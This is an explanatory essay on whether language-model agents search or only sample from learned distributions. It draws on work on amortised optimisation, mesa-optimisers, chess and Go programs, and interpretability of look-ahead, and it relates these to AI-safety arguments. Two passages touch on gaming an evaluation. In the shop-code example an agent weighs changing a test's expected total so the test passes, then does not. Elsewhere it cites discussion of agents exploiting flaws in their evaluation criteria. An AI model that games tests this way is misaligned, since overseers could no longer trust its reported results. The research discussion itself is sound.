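# Whether language-model agents propose actions from learned distributions or by search

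## How a language-model agent comes to act, and the claim about it

A language-model agent carries out tasks by generating text, some of which a second program executes as commands. People use such agents to repair software, handle customer complaints, analyse data and look things up. The text comes from a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text. The second program, the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), is ordinary code that gives the model its input, runs the commands it produces and returns the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the agent as a language model plus a harness.

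Everything a language-model agent does begins as generated text, so the actions it considers come from a probability distribution shaped by training. Some writers on AI safety conclude that the agent does not search through possible plans the way a chess program searches through possible moves, and is therefore unlikely to come up with a plan that has no counterpart in its training. Whether that follows depends on how the agent works.

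### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15.

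Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Most common English words take one token each, while words in other languages tend to take more. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and takes 27 tokens.

To generate text, a program samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to the model's probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again, so each token becomes part of the input for every later prediction. If the draw above yields "all", the next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

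The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. "All the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, as a continuation of the phrase. The general form is the chain rule, which *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) writes over a sequence of *m* tokens:

P(t₁, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". A product like this shrinks fast as the text gets longer. If each of twenty tokens had a probability of 0.9 when drawn, the whole text has a probability of about 12%. The number of possible texts also grows fast with length. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of twenty tokens. No program could list them all and pick the best. The same arithmetic applies to a plan that an agent writes out in words, except that one plan can be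 worded in many ways, and the plan's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those wordings.

The probabilities themselves start as raw scores, one per token, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p, and it has one adjustable setting, the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Hydari and Iqbal illustrate it with a customer-service agent that has four possible next steps, and they treat each step as a single token. The raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 in every column below, and only the temperature changes.

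| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The chance of denying the request rises from less than one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. The ranking of the four steps never changes, and no temperature brings any of them to zero because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, temperature leaves every token some chance of appearing. Top-k sampling, a different setting, does remove tokens. It keeps the k most likely ones, sets the probability of the rest to zero and rescales what remains. With k at 3, the agent in the table could never deny a request. So whether an output is very unlikely or impossible depends on the operator's settings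 as well as on training.

An operator can also switch off the randomness and always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. This can still miss the most likely text. Suppose one opening token has a probability of 0.6 but none of its follow-ups exceeds 0.5, while another opening token has a probability of 0.4 and a follow-up at 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces a two-token text with a probability of at most 0.30, missing the one at 0.36.

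### Text prediction, then reinforcement learning

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. At each position in an enormous collection of text, the network outputs a distribution over the next token, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Each prediction starts from the true text even when the previous prediction was wrong, so at this stage the network only continues text already in the collection. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, class this as behaviour cloning, the imitation of a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The result,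 called a base model, will often answer a question because its training text contained many questions followed by answers. Developers usually then train it on written instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses of which a person or another model preferred one.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on examples. The model generates answers, or whole runs of actions, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, the reward. The algorithm then makes the tokens of high-reward attempts more probable and those of low-reward attempts less probable. In mathematics and programming, another program can do the scoring by checking whether an answer is correct, code compiles or the software's tests pass. One widely used method samples several attempts at the same task and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. Van Duijn and colleagues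 stress that such a learner produces its training data as it goes. This matters for the claim because a model trained this way has also learned from text that no human wrote, and its probabilities no longer just estimate what a human author would have written next.

### An agent repairs a failing test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop's code, which fails one automated test. The test places a discounted order and checks that the total is 90, but the code returns 100.

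The scaffold first builds a prompt from the developer's request, a list of the commands the agent may use and the error message from the test. The model continues this text. It first reasons, in what is known as a chain of thought, that 100 looks like the price before the discount, so either the discount function is broken or the checkout code never calls it. It then writes a command to open the checkout file. Special markers usually set such commands apart from free text, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The scaffold finds the markers, runs the command and adds the contents of the file to the text, which completes one turn.

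In the next turn the model continues from a longer text, which now shows that the checkout code adds up prices without calling the discount function. In its new reasoning, the model mentions two ways to make the test pass. It could add the missing call, or it could change the total that the test expects from 90 to 100, which would leave the customer overcharged. The model then writes a command that adds the call. In a third turn it reruns the test. The test passes, and the model writes a closing message instead of another command.

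*Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) formalizes this process as a policy, a rule that assigns each situation a probability distribution over actions. The policy has four parts: the language model, its sampling settings, a prompt template, and a function that extracts an action from the generated text. At each step, the agent fills in the template, samples a text and extracts an action from it. Every action therefore comes from sampled text, unless the text contains no valid action and the agent uses a fallback, such as doing nothing or making a random move.

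A candidate action is any action or plan that the agent generates for consideration, whether or not it carries it out. In the shop example, changing the expected total was a candidate that appeared only in the agent's reasoning. Adding the missing call appeared first in the reasoning and then as a command. The command to open the checkout file was the only candidate the agent produced at that point.

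The agent chooses when the sampler draws the tokens of the command. By then the reasoning is part of the input, so a sentence in favour of adding the call makes the matching command more probable. An agent this simple has no separate procedure that scores the two repairs and compares them. Some scaffolds add one. For example, a scaffold might request five versions of the repair, run the test on each and keep a version that passes, in which case the scaffold makes the choice.

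Chance also matters more than a tidy example suggests. Hydari and Iqbal show how sampling one different token can lead to a different course of action. If the sampler had drawn the name of the discount file in the first turn, the agent would have read different code and based its later reasoning on it.

### The claim in four premises

The main source for the claim is *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay Beren Millidge wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture around the end of 2022, before developers used reinforcement learning to produce today's reasoning models. Millidge contrasts systems that compare alternatives to find a good answer to each new case with systems that have learned a function from cases to answers beforehand and then only evaluate it. Millidge calls the second approach amortised optimisation and places nearly all current machine learning under it, including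 language models.

Millidge argues that a learned function of this sort estimates how solutions are distributed in its training data. If the data are unlikely to contain the true solution to a problem, perhaps because finding it takes abilities far beyond those behind the rest of the data, an accurate estimate gives that solution a low probability. Millidge's example is a proposal to ask a future GPT model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such book, only present-day speculation about what it might say, and a better model would only reproduce that speculation more faithfully. On this view, the model could produce the true textbook only by a lucky error of generalisation, and such errors should become rarer as models improve. Millidge expects the behaviour of such systems in unfamiliar situations to "concentrate around previous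 behaviour".

The essay does not number its steps. Set out one by one and applied to agents, they are these:

- P1: An agent's candidate actions are samples from a learned distribution; the agent does not find them by search.
- P2: That distribution recombines patterns from training.
- P3: Plans absent from training are therefore improbable.
- P4: This still holds in deployment, when people put the agent to use in situations that its training may not have covered.

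The conclusion is that a language-model agent does not search the space of possible plans and is unlikely to propose a plan that has no counterpart in its training.

P1 restricts what an agent will do less than it seems to. A reader who replied to Conjecture fairly objected that "Everything can be phrased as distribution modelling". Even a chess program that examines every line of play defines a distribution over moves, with all the weight on the move it judges best. We therefore can't infer which actions are likely just from knowing that an agent samples them. Any restriction has to come from P2 and P3, and both contain vague terms. Whether a plan recombines patterns depends on what counts as a pattern, since almost any text recombines single words but hardly any new plan recombines whole plans. "Absent from training" could mean absent from the human-written text, or absent also from the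 millions of attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. P4 then extends to new situations a result that the earlier premises establish, at best, for familiar ones.

Millidge qualifies these premises, allowing that a network might learn to search internally. Millidge also treats chain of thought as a very basic form of planning and expects advanced AI to mix learned responses with search, as people do.

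The claim matters first for invention. If it holds, an agent can find the missing call in the shop's code because programmers have written up thousands of similar faults, but it would seldom find a kind of proof or drug design that nobody had described. If asked for ideas beyond its training, it would mostly return well-phrased versions of ideas people already have.

It matters as much for safety. With enough computing power, a planner that searches can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it did before, and its developers may get no warning. Millidge argues that a learned policy should be easier to predict. If its training data give little weight to unsafe outcomes, more computing power and better algorithms should make it safer, and the main remaining danger is that it generalises wrongly. A developer who accepted this argument could worry less about harmful plans the agent had never been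 shown and more about what the training data contain. But the same reasoning applies to useful plans, so it also implies that the agent would never think of an unprecedented cure.

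## What distinguishes sampling from search

P1 contrasts sampling with search. Many systems do some of both, though the difference sounds clear when the examples are a chatbot and a chess engine. Writers on AI safety also use two different criteria to separate them. Millidge's criterion is when a system does its work, while an older definition is based on the structure of the computation.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

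Direct optimisation begins when a new case arrives. Millidge's standard example is a program that builds a tree of possible continuations for each move and picks the move with the best prospects. With more computing power, it can build a larger tree. Amortised optimisation happens beforehand, in training. It is called amortised because the computation done in training is spread over all the answers that the learned function later gives.

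Readers found faults in the formulas Millidge gave for the two. One formula minimised over a variable that it had already averaged away, and the other labelled the parameters of the learned function as though they were the answer. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives a sound pair. Let x be a case, y a possible answer and f(y; x) the cost of giving that answer in that case. Let g be the learned function and θ its parameters. Slightly rewritten, the pair is:

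Direct: y(x) = arg min_y f(y; x)

Amortised: θ̂ = arg min_θ E[f(g(x; θ); x)], and then y(x) = g(x; θ̂)

"Arg min" means the value that makes the expression smallest, and E is an average over the training cases. The first line minimises over answers, separately for each case. The second minimises over parameters, once for all cases, with no minimising afterwards. For a walking robot, x is the position and speed of its joints, y is the force to apply at each joint, and f measures how badly that choice serves the goal. A direct optimiser solves the problem again at every instant, while an amortised one runs a trained network. In one of Amos's examples, a network answers a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, and solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

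Instead of minimising the cost, training can also minimise the distance between g's answer and a known solution. Pretraining resembles this version, with human text as the solutions. Reinforcement learning resembles the version in the formula, except that it maximises a reward instead of minimising a cost, and it doesn't require known solutions. Millidge's picture of a function fitted to a dataset of solutions therefore suits a base model better than one trained with reinforcement learning.

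Amos also describes an in-between type, the semi-amortised model. A fully amortised model doesn't use the cost f after training, but a semi-amortised model starts from a learned guess and uses f to improve it, usually over several rounds. The agent that repaired the shop's code worked somewhat like a semi-amortised model. It drew its first repair from the learned distribution and then ran the test. If the test had failed, the model would have written its next attempt with the error message in its context.

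Millidge distinguishes the two types most sharply by imagining unlimited computing power. A direct optimiser would then find the best answer, while an amortised one would only match the distribution of answers in its training data more closely. This holds if the data stay fixed but, as one reader objected, a developer could use the extra computing power to generate more attempts for the system to learn from, and the learned function could then include whatever a direct optimiser would have found.

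### Search as a structure inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A system that gets good results without such a search doesn't qualify. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters, but the trained network may or may not be one. If it is, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser.

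They offer a toy model of when training would produce one. Suppose training can apply a fixed amount of optimisation P, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. The system will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own behaviour. Training can divide all of P among the N kinds, or it can spend part of it, f(x), on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up. (This f is a different function from Amos's cost.) Each kind of situation then receives

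(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a search procedure uses 400 of them but adds 30 bits for each kind of situation. With two kinds of situation, training without search supplies 500 bits to each, and training with search supplies 330. With a hundred kinds, the figures are 10 and 36. Search is better when situations vary a lot, as they do for an agent that works for millions of people. This calculation leaves out a great deal, including whether training can find such a procedure.

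Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition. *Searching for Search*, an essay from Conjecture, shows how hard it is to write one. An image classifier narrows a huge range of possible pictures down to one label, yet few people would say that it searches. On a loose enough definition, every function searches, because we can define an objective that is 1 for whatever output the function gives and 0 for everything else, and the function always maximises it. This mirrors the objection that everything can be phrased as distribution modelling. Requiring an explicit objective rules out this trick, but then researchers must find the objective inside the network, and they don't know what form it would take.

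Whether an agent counts as searching also depends on what one counts as the system. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, and no layer can feed its output back into itself. *Searching for Search* points out that this limits the number of sequential steps, and that a network would have to learn an evaluation procedure several times to use it several times. An agent gets around this limit because each token it writes becomes input for the next. So a network that can't search while producing one token may still search over a page of reasoning, and a scaffold can search using a network that does neither.

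### How many drafts, how scored, how revised

According to *Searching for Search*, the clearest examples of search generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the evaluations to refine the next candidates. A system can do one of these without the others, so it is better to ask separately how many alternatives it generates, whether it scores them by their predicted or tested consequences, and whether the scores change what it generates next.

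Greedy decoding shows why the second question matters. At every step it compares tens of thousands of tokens and takes the one with the highest score. But the score measures how likely the token is to come next, which may have nothing to do with whether the resulting command would repair the shop's code. A scaffold that requests five repairs compares far fewer alternatives, but it scores each one by testing what it does.

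Numbers help here. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with 20 options at each step, and only one sequence succeeds. There are 20¹⁰ possible plans, or about 10¹³. A program that checked a million plans per second would need about four months to get through them. Now suppose a model's learned distribution gives the good plan a probability of 0.05. The chance that at least one of four independent drafts contains it is

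1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

Four uniformly random guesses would have a chance of about 4 in 10¹³. Picking one plan out of 10¹³ takes about 43 bits of information, while picking out a plan with a probability of 0.05 takes about 4.3 bits. Training has supplied the other 39 bits. The remaining difficulty is the same as guessing one step from 20 options when the other nine steps are known.

The 19% is the chance that the good plan is among the drafts. An agent succeeds that often only if it has a reliable test for which draft is good. If it picks one at random, it succeeds 5% of the time, the same as if it had written a single draft.

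Revising each step can raise the success rate far more than drawing several full drafts. A 0.05 probability of completing a ten-step plan corresponds to about 0.74 per step. If the agent can check each step as soon as it writes it and try up to four times before moving on, its chance of getting any one step right is about 99.5%, and its chance of completing the plan is about 96%. It writes at most 40 steps, as many as in four full drafts. The assumption that mistakes show at once is generous, since many tasks reveal them only at the end. Under that assumption, the same model with the same learned distribution succeeds 5% of the time with one draft, 19% with four full drafts, and 96% with step-by-step revision.

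### Whether a conditional sample is a maximum

Picking the best of a few samples is different from finding the best plan that exists. Some people have argued that sampling is still a kind of maximising. The debate was sharpest in the comments on a post by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner about agents that exploit flaws in their own evaluation criteria. One commenter compared the human mind to an image generator steered by a classifier, because the mind has a model of plausible plans and shifts it towards plans that would work. The commenter thought this differed from searching for the highest-scoring plan of all, which may well be nonsense that the scorer rates highly by mistake.

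Another commenter answered with a derivation. Let M be the learned distribution over plans and u(y) the value of plan y. Now choose a new distribution Π that makes the average value high without departing far from M:

maximise E_Π[u] − KL(Π‖M)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The solution is

Π(y) ∝ M(y) × exp(u(y))

so each plan keeps its learned probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value. If M gives the good plan a probability of 0.05 and its value is 3 units above that of every other plan, the factor is about 20 and the new probability is about 0.51. If all successful plans have the same value and failing plans have a value of minus infinity, what remains is M restricted to the successful plans. That is exactly what it means to condition on success, so conditioning is the solution to a maximisation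 problem.

The first commenter proposed a counterexample. Suppose someone wants a 600-token essay in praise of a company. One method is to sample five essays from a language model and keep the most favourable, which should give something readable. Another is to score every possible 600-token text on how favourable it is, with a penalty for improbability, and take the highest-scoring one. The commenter expected the second method to return the word "good" 600 times.

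The penalty may not prevent this, because there are so many possible sensible essays that each one is extremely improbable. A particular essay whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.3 has a probability of about 10⁻³¹⁴. Suppose the model starts repeating "good" in only one of a billion essays, but then continues with a probability of 0.99 per token. The repetitive text has a probability of about 10⁻¹², far higher than that of any sensible essay, although a sampler would almost never produce it.

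Both sides had a point, and they largely agreed in the end. The derivation finds the best distribution to draw plans from, but a single draw needn't be the best plan or even close to it. A sampler mostly returns typical plans rather than the extreme ones a maximiser returns.

The difference narrows when the condition is rarely met. If only one plan in a million meets it, conditioning has to raise the probability of such plans a millionfold. One commenter thought a real system would then mostly produce nonsense, while another thought a capable enough system could have large effects on the world. An ordinary scaffold raises probabilities far less, since picking one of four drafts can raise any plan's probability at most fourfold.

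### Chess without a search tree

Chess was long the standard example of a task that needs search. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a plain network trained to play well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer that reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Possible reasons for the gap are that people tend to resign lost positions while programs don't, and that programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

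The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained the transformer to predict these estimates. Memorisation cannot explain the transformer's strength, because almost every game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

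Ruoss and colleagues describe the result as play without explicit search, but by the three questions it is a mixed case. Ordinary code lists every legal move, about 30 on average, the network predicts the chance of winning after each, and the code plays the best. The program therefore generates alternatives and scores them by predicted consequences, but it does not look ahead along sequences of moves or revise its choice. It also relies on a great deal of search that Stockfish did before training, which makes it a clear example of amortisation.

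The comparison with two other chess programs is more informative, because Ruoss and colleagues tested each in three modes. These ratings come from a tournament among the programs, so they can't be compared directly with the online ratings.

| Program | How it picks a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Likeliest move | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Best-scoring move | 1992 | 82.0% |
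| AlphaZero | Tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Likeliest move | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Best-scoring move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | Best-scoring move | 2299 | 95.4% |

In both AlphaZero and Leela, playing the best-scoring move worked better than playing the most likely one, and tree search improved play more than scoring did. Leela still did better with its most likely move than AlphaZero did with its best-scoring move, so a better learned distribution can make up for a weaker way of choosing moves.

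In a winning position, several moves may lead to a near-certain win, and the transformer can't distinguish between them. Because it evaluates each position afresh, it could start one winning plan, switch to another and never finish the game. To prevent this, the "searchless" player used Stockfish, an engine that does search, whenever the top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%.

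None of this refutes Hubinger and colleagues' guess, which was about what happens inside the network. Ruoss and colleagues found that a 16-layer network did slightly better than an 8-layer network with the same number of parameters, but 32 layers brought no further gain. This is consistent with a calculation that proceeds layer by layer, but also with other explanations.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) reports that its network recognises a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break, and finds the only move that reaches a draw. Lookahead of a fixed length could not prove that a fortress will hold forever, so here the network has probably learned to recognise a pattern, though researchers can tell recognition from search only by looking inside such networks.

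### Move 37

The best-known case of search finding something unlikely under a learned distribution is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo astonished commentators with move 37, which Google reported had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human".

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how an earlier version of AlphaGo chose its moves. A position in Go allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences. The program therefore explores only a tiny selection. A network trained on 30 million positions from games by strong human players gives every legal move a probability P. The program then simulates thousands of continuations, and at each point it follows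 the move with the highest sum

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, and N is the number of those simulations. At first the program mostly tries moves that people would play. As N grows, the bonus u shrinks and the results count for more. At the end the program plays the move it has visited most.

An unlikely move can therefore still be chosen. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.0001, and the program so far rates them equally. Once the program has tried the likely move about 3,000 times, the two moves have equal bonuses. The program then tries the unlikely move too, and if the simulations go well, that move's Q rises and the program simulates it more often. For AlphaGo, the answer to the second and third questions is yes, because it scores moves by their predicted consequences and uses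 the scores to choose what to examine next.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not AlphaGo's estimate of how good the move was. Google did not say which network produced the figure, though the network trained on human games is the likely source. Google gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win, so a move with this probability is rare for people but not beyond them.

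In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still counts move 37, ten years later, as a sign that AI was ready to tackle real scientific problems. The lesson for P1 is narrower. Search promoted a move that imitation alone would almost never have produced, which supports Millidge's view that the two methods can produce different results. But search could consider the move because the rules of Go determine which moves are legal. A program can go through all 250 legal moves, so even the least likely of them gets a probability and may be explored. An agent that writes plans in words has no such list. If the model gives a plan a probability of 1 in 10,000, a scaffold that requests four drafts will get that plan about once in 2,500 tries, and can't promote it in the others.

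Silver and colleagues also report two results that complicate ranking search above sampling. They improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning and let it play without search, sampling each move from its distribution. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a search program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. But when they used this stronger network to propose moves for AlphaGo's search, AlphaGo played worse than with the network that imitated people. Their explanation is that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best.

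### How people come up with options

People don't go through all their options either. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and concluded that people by default consider actions that are likely to occur and generally valuable. An earlier paper, *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016), described two stages. Out of habit, people first think of a few actions that have generally worked well in the past, whatever the present circumstances. They then use planning to evaluate these few in light of the circumstances. In the paper's simulations, this division gave the best balance between choosing accurately and limiting the effort of planning, and eight experiments supported the two-stage account.

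When someone decides what to cook for a guest who is allergic to nuts, a few favourite dishes come to mind because they usually turn out well. The cook then thinks about the guest and rules out the pesto. A dish that would suit this guest perfectly, but that the cook has never made, may not come to mind. In *Generation and Choice Rely on Distinct Forms of Value*, Morris cites a 2017 study by Peters, Fellows and Sheldon of patients with damage to a brain region crucial for storing how valuable things are. These patients had trouble coming up with options in the first place.

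The first of these stages looks a lot like sampling from a learned distribution. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Counterfactual Thinking* also calls it sampling when people imagine alternatives to what happened. In its account, people draw a few possibilities according to how likely and how valuable each one is, then reason about those few. The resemblance to a language model is loose, since nobody has shown that the mechanisms are alike. But if sampling candidates ruled out search, then people would not be searching even when they compare three flats before signing a lease, which would be a strange conclusion.

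People also search without listing complete plans. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a long journey. Almost any workable plan involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, so a traveller can decide on those steps before choosing a destination. Each constraint rules out many plans that the traveller never lists, so the number of plans someone considers is a poor measure of how much they have searched.

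The step in P1 from "samples its candidates" to "does not search" therefore fails. It would work only if search had to be exhaustive, and by that standard neither AlphaGo nor any chess engine that beat a champion searched. Two agents can draw candidates from the same learned distribution and differ in whether they search. An agent that writes four plans out of 10¹³, tests them and keeps the best is searching, though within a very small set, while an agent that writes one command and runs it without comparing alternatives in its reasoning or inside its network is not.

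## Evidence on whether trained agents search

An agent that samples its candidate actions can still search, but that doesn't mean trained agents do. Search could happen inside the network while it computes a single token, in the reasoning the model writes before it acts, or in a scaffold that compares several drafts. Researchers have found evidence of search in all three places, though most of the evidence for search inside the network comes from chess and small models.

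### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied whether the network of Leela Chess Zero, run without its tree search, had learned to work out future moves. The network takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability. Leela's developers trained it to reproduce the results of tree searches by an earlier version. In Millidge's terms it is an amortised optimiser, and it could have learned only which moves tend to be good in which kinds of position.

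The researchers needed positions that require looking ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move, and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself could not. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight looks like a blunder unless one sees the rook move coming, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

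If Leela takes the rook move into account, something inside the network should represent it. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them at each of its 15 layers, so the researchers could test one square at a time. Their technique, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position in which a different move is best.
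3. Run it on the puzzle again, but replace the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered position.

If Leela's confidence in the right move collapses, that square held information the network needed.

At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Replacing the numbers for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

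The researchers also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried this information from the third move's destination to the first's. Cutting that connection, a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

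This evidence concerns a single line of play, in positions chosen because they were likely to need look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines. Leela gave the first move of each line a probability of around one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, as one would expect if Leela's evaluation of each first move depended partly on the moves that follow.

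Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and, very faintly, the seventh. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle and almost disappeared for some types. Cruz concedes that such experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

A network can look ahead and still play the move that its training has made habitual. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", and reports that learned priors override look-ahead.

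The look-ahead matters for P1 because it happens before any sampling. A program that draws a move from Leela's probabilities is sampling from a learned distribution, but the network may have evaluated the move's consequences while computing those probabilities.

### Planning ahead in language models

The best-known comparable result for a commercial language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began writing the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had more than one ending available and built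 the line towards the one it selected. However, choosing a final word is much more limited than comparing plans by their consequences.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) looked more systematically for retained alternatives, in small models that they mostly trained themselves. In one task, the model reads a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points, then writes a route from a start to a goal. Each list contains two correct routes and a decoy, and the three share no intermediate points. The researchers took the model's internal activity as it read the list, compressed it into a short code, and measured how much information the code contained about each route.

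On short routes, the code carried 6.3 to 7.6 times as much information about the correct route that the model did not take as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio fell to 1.5 to 1.8. So the model had distinguished the unused correct route from the decoy before writing anything, though less clearly on the longer, harder problems.

How far ahead the models prepared depended on the task. When they continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about upcoming tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. On short routes, the code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which suggests that the model worked backwards from the goal. These results are averages over many examples, and they show what information is present, not how the model uses it, so a model could retain a second route without comparing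 it with the first.

Other results suggest that search inside the network has tight limits. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find connections in graphs, using practically unlimited examples. With the right mix of examples, the transformers learned to search. They tracked which points could be reached from every point in the graph at once, and each layer extended these sets of reachable points. But learning became harder as the graphs grew, and neither adding parameters nor letting the model write out its search step by step solved the problem.

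At this level, P1 is wrong as a general rule, because some networks look ahead or keep alternatives before they produce a token. It may still be roughly right about complicated plans, since none of these experiments shows a language model comparing several complete plans before it writes the first word.

### Search in the reasoning text

Written reasoning gives a model more room to try different approaches. Suppose someone asks it to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once. The model might write that 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 is only 22, then notice that 8 × 3 is 24 but find no way to use up the other 3 and 8. Next it might try fractions and find that 8 ÷ 3 is 2⅔, 3 − 2⅔ is ⅓, and 8 ÷ ⅓ is 24.

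The model samples every token of this text, as described in P1. The process as a whole is still a search by any of the standards set out earlier, because the model generates several alternatives, checks each one and uses the failures to choose what to try next.

In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that training can teach a very small transformer to search in a simple kind of task, even when the only reward comes at the end. The agent starts at the top of a tree whose layout it can't see. Each node is either a junction with k branches below it or a leaf where the path ends, and one leaf is the goal. At every step, the agent observes which node it is on and whether that node is a junction, a wrong leaf or the goal. It then moves down a branch or back up.

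The agent receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. An illegal move, such as taking the same branch from the same junction twice, ends the attempt with no reward. Nobody shows the agent a correct route or tells it when to turn back. Its input is the record of its actions and observations so far, much as a language model's input includes its own earlier reasoning.

The transformer has two attention heads, which here look back through that record:

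- One head finds the agent's earlier visits to the current node and lowers the score of each branch it has already taken from there.
- The other head responds to the type of node. It raises the score of going up at a wrong leaf and lowers it at a junction.

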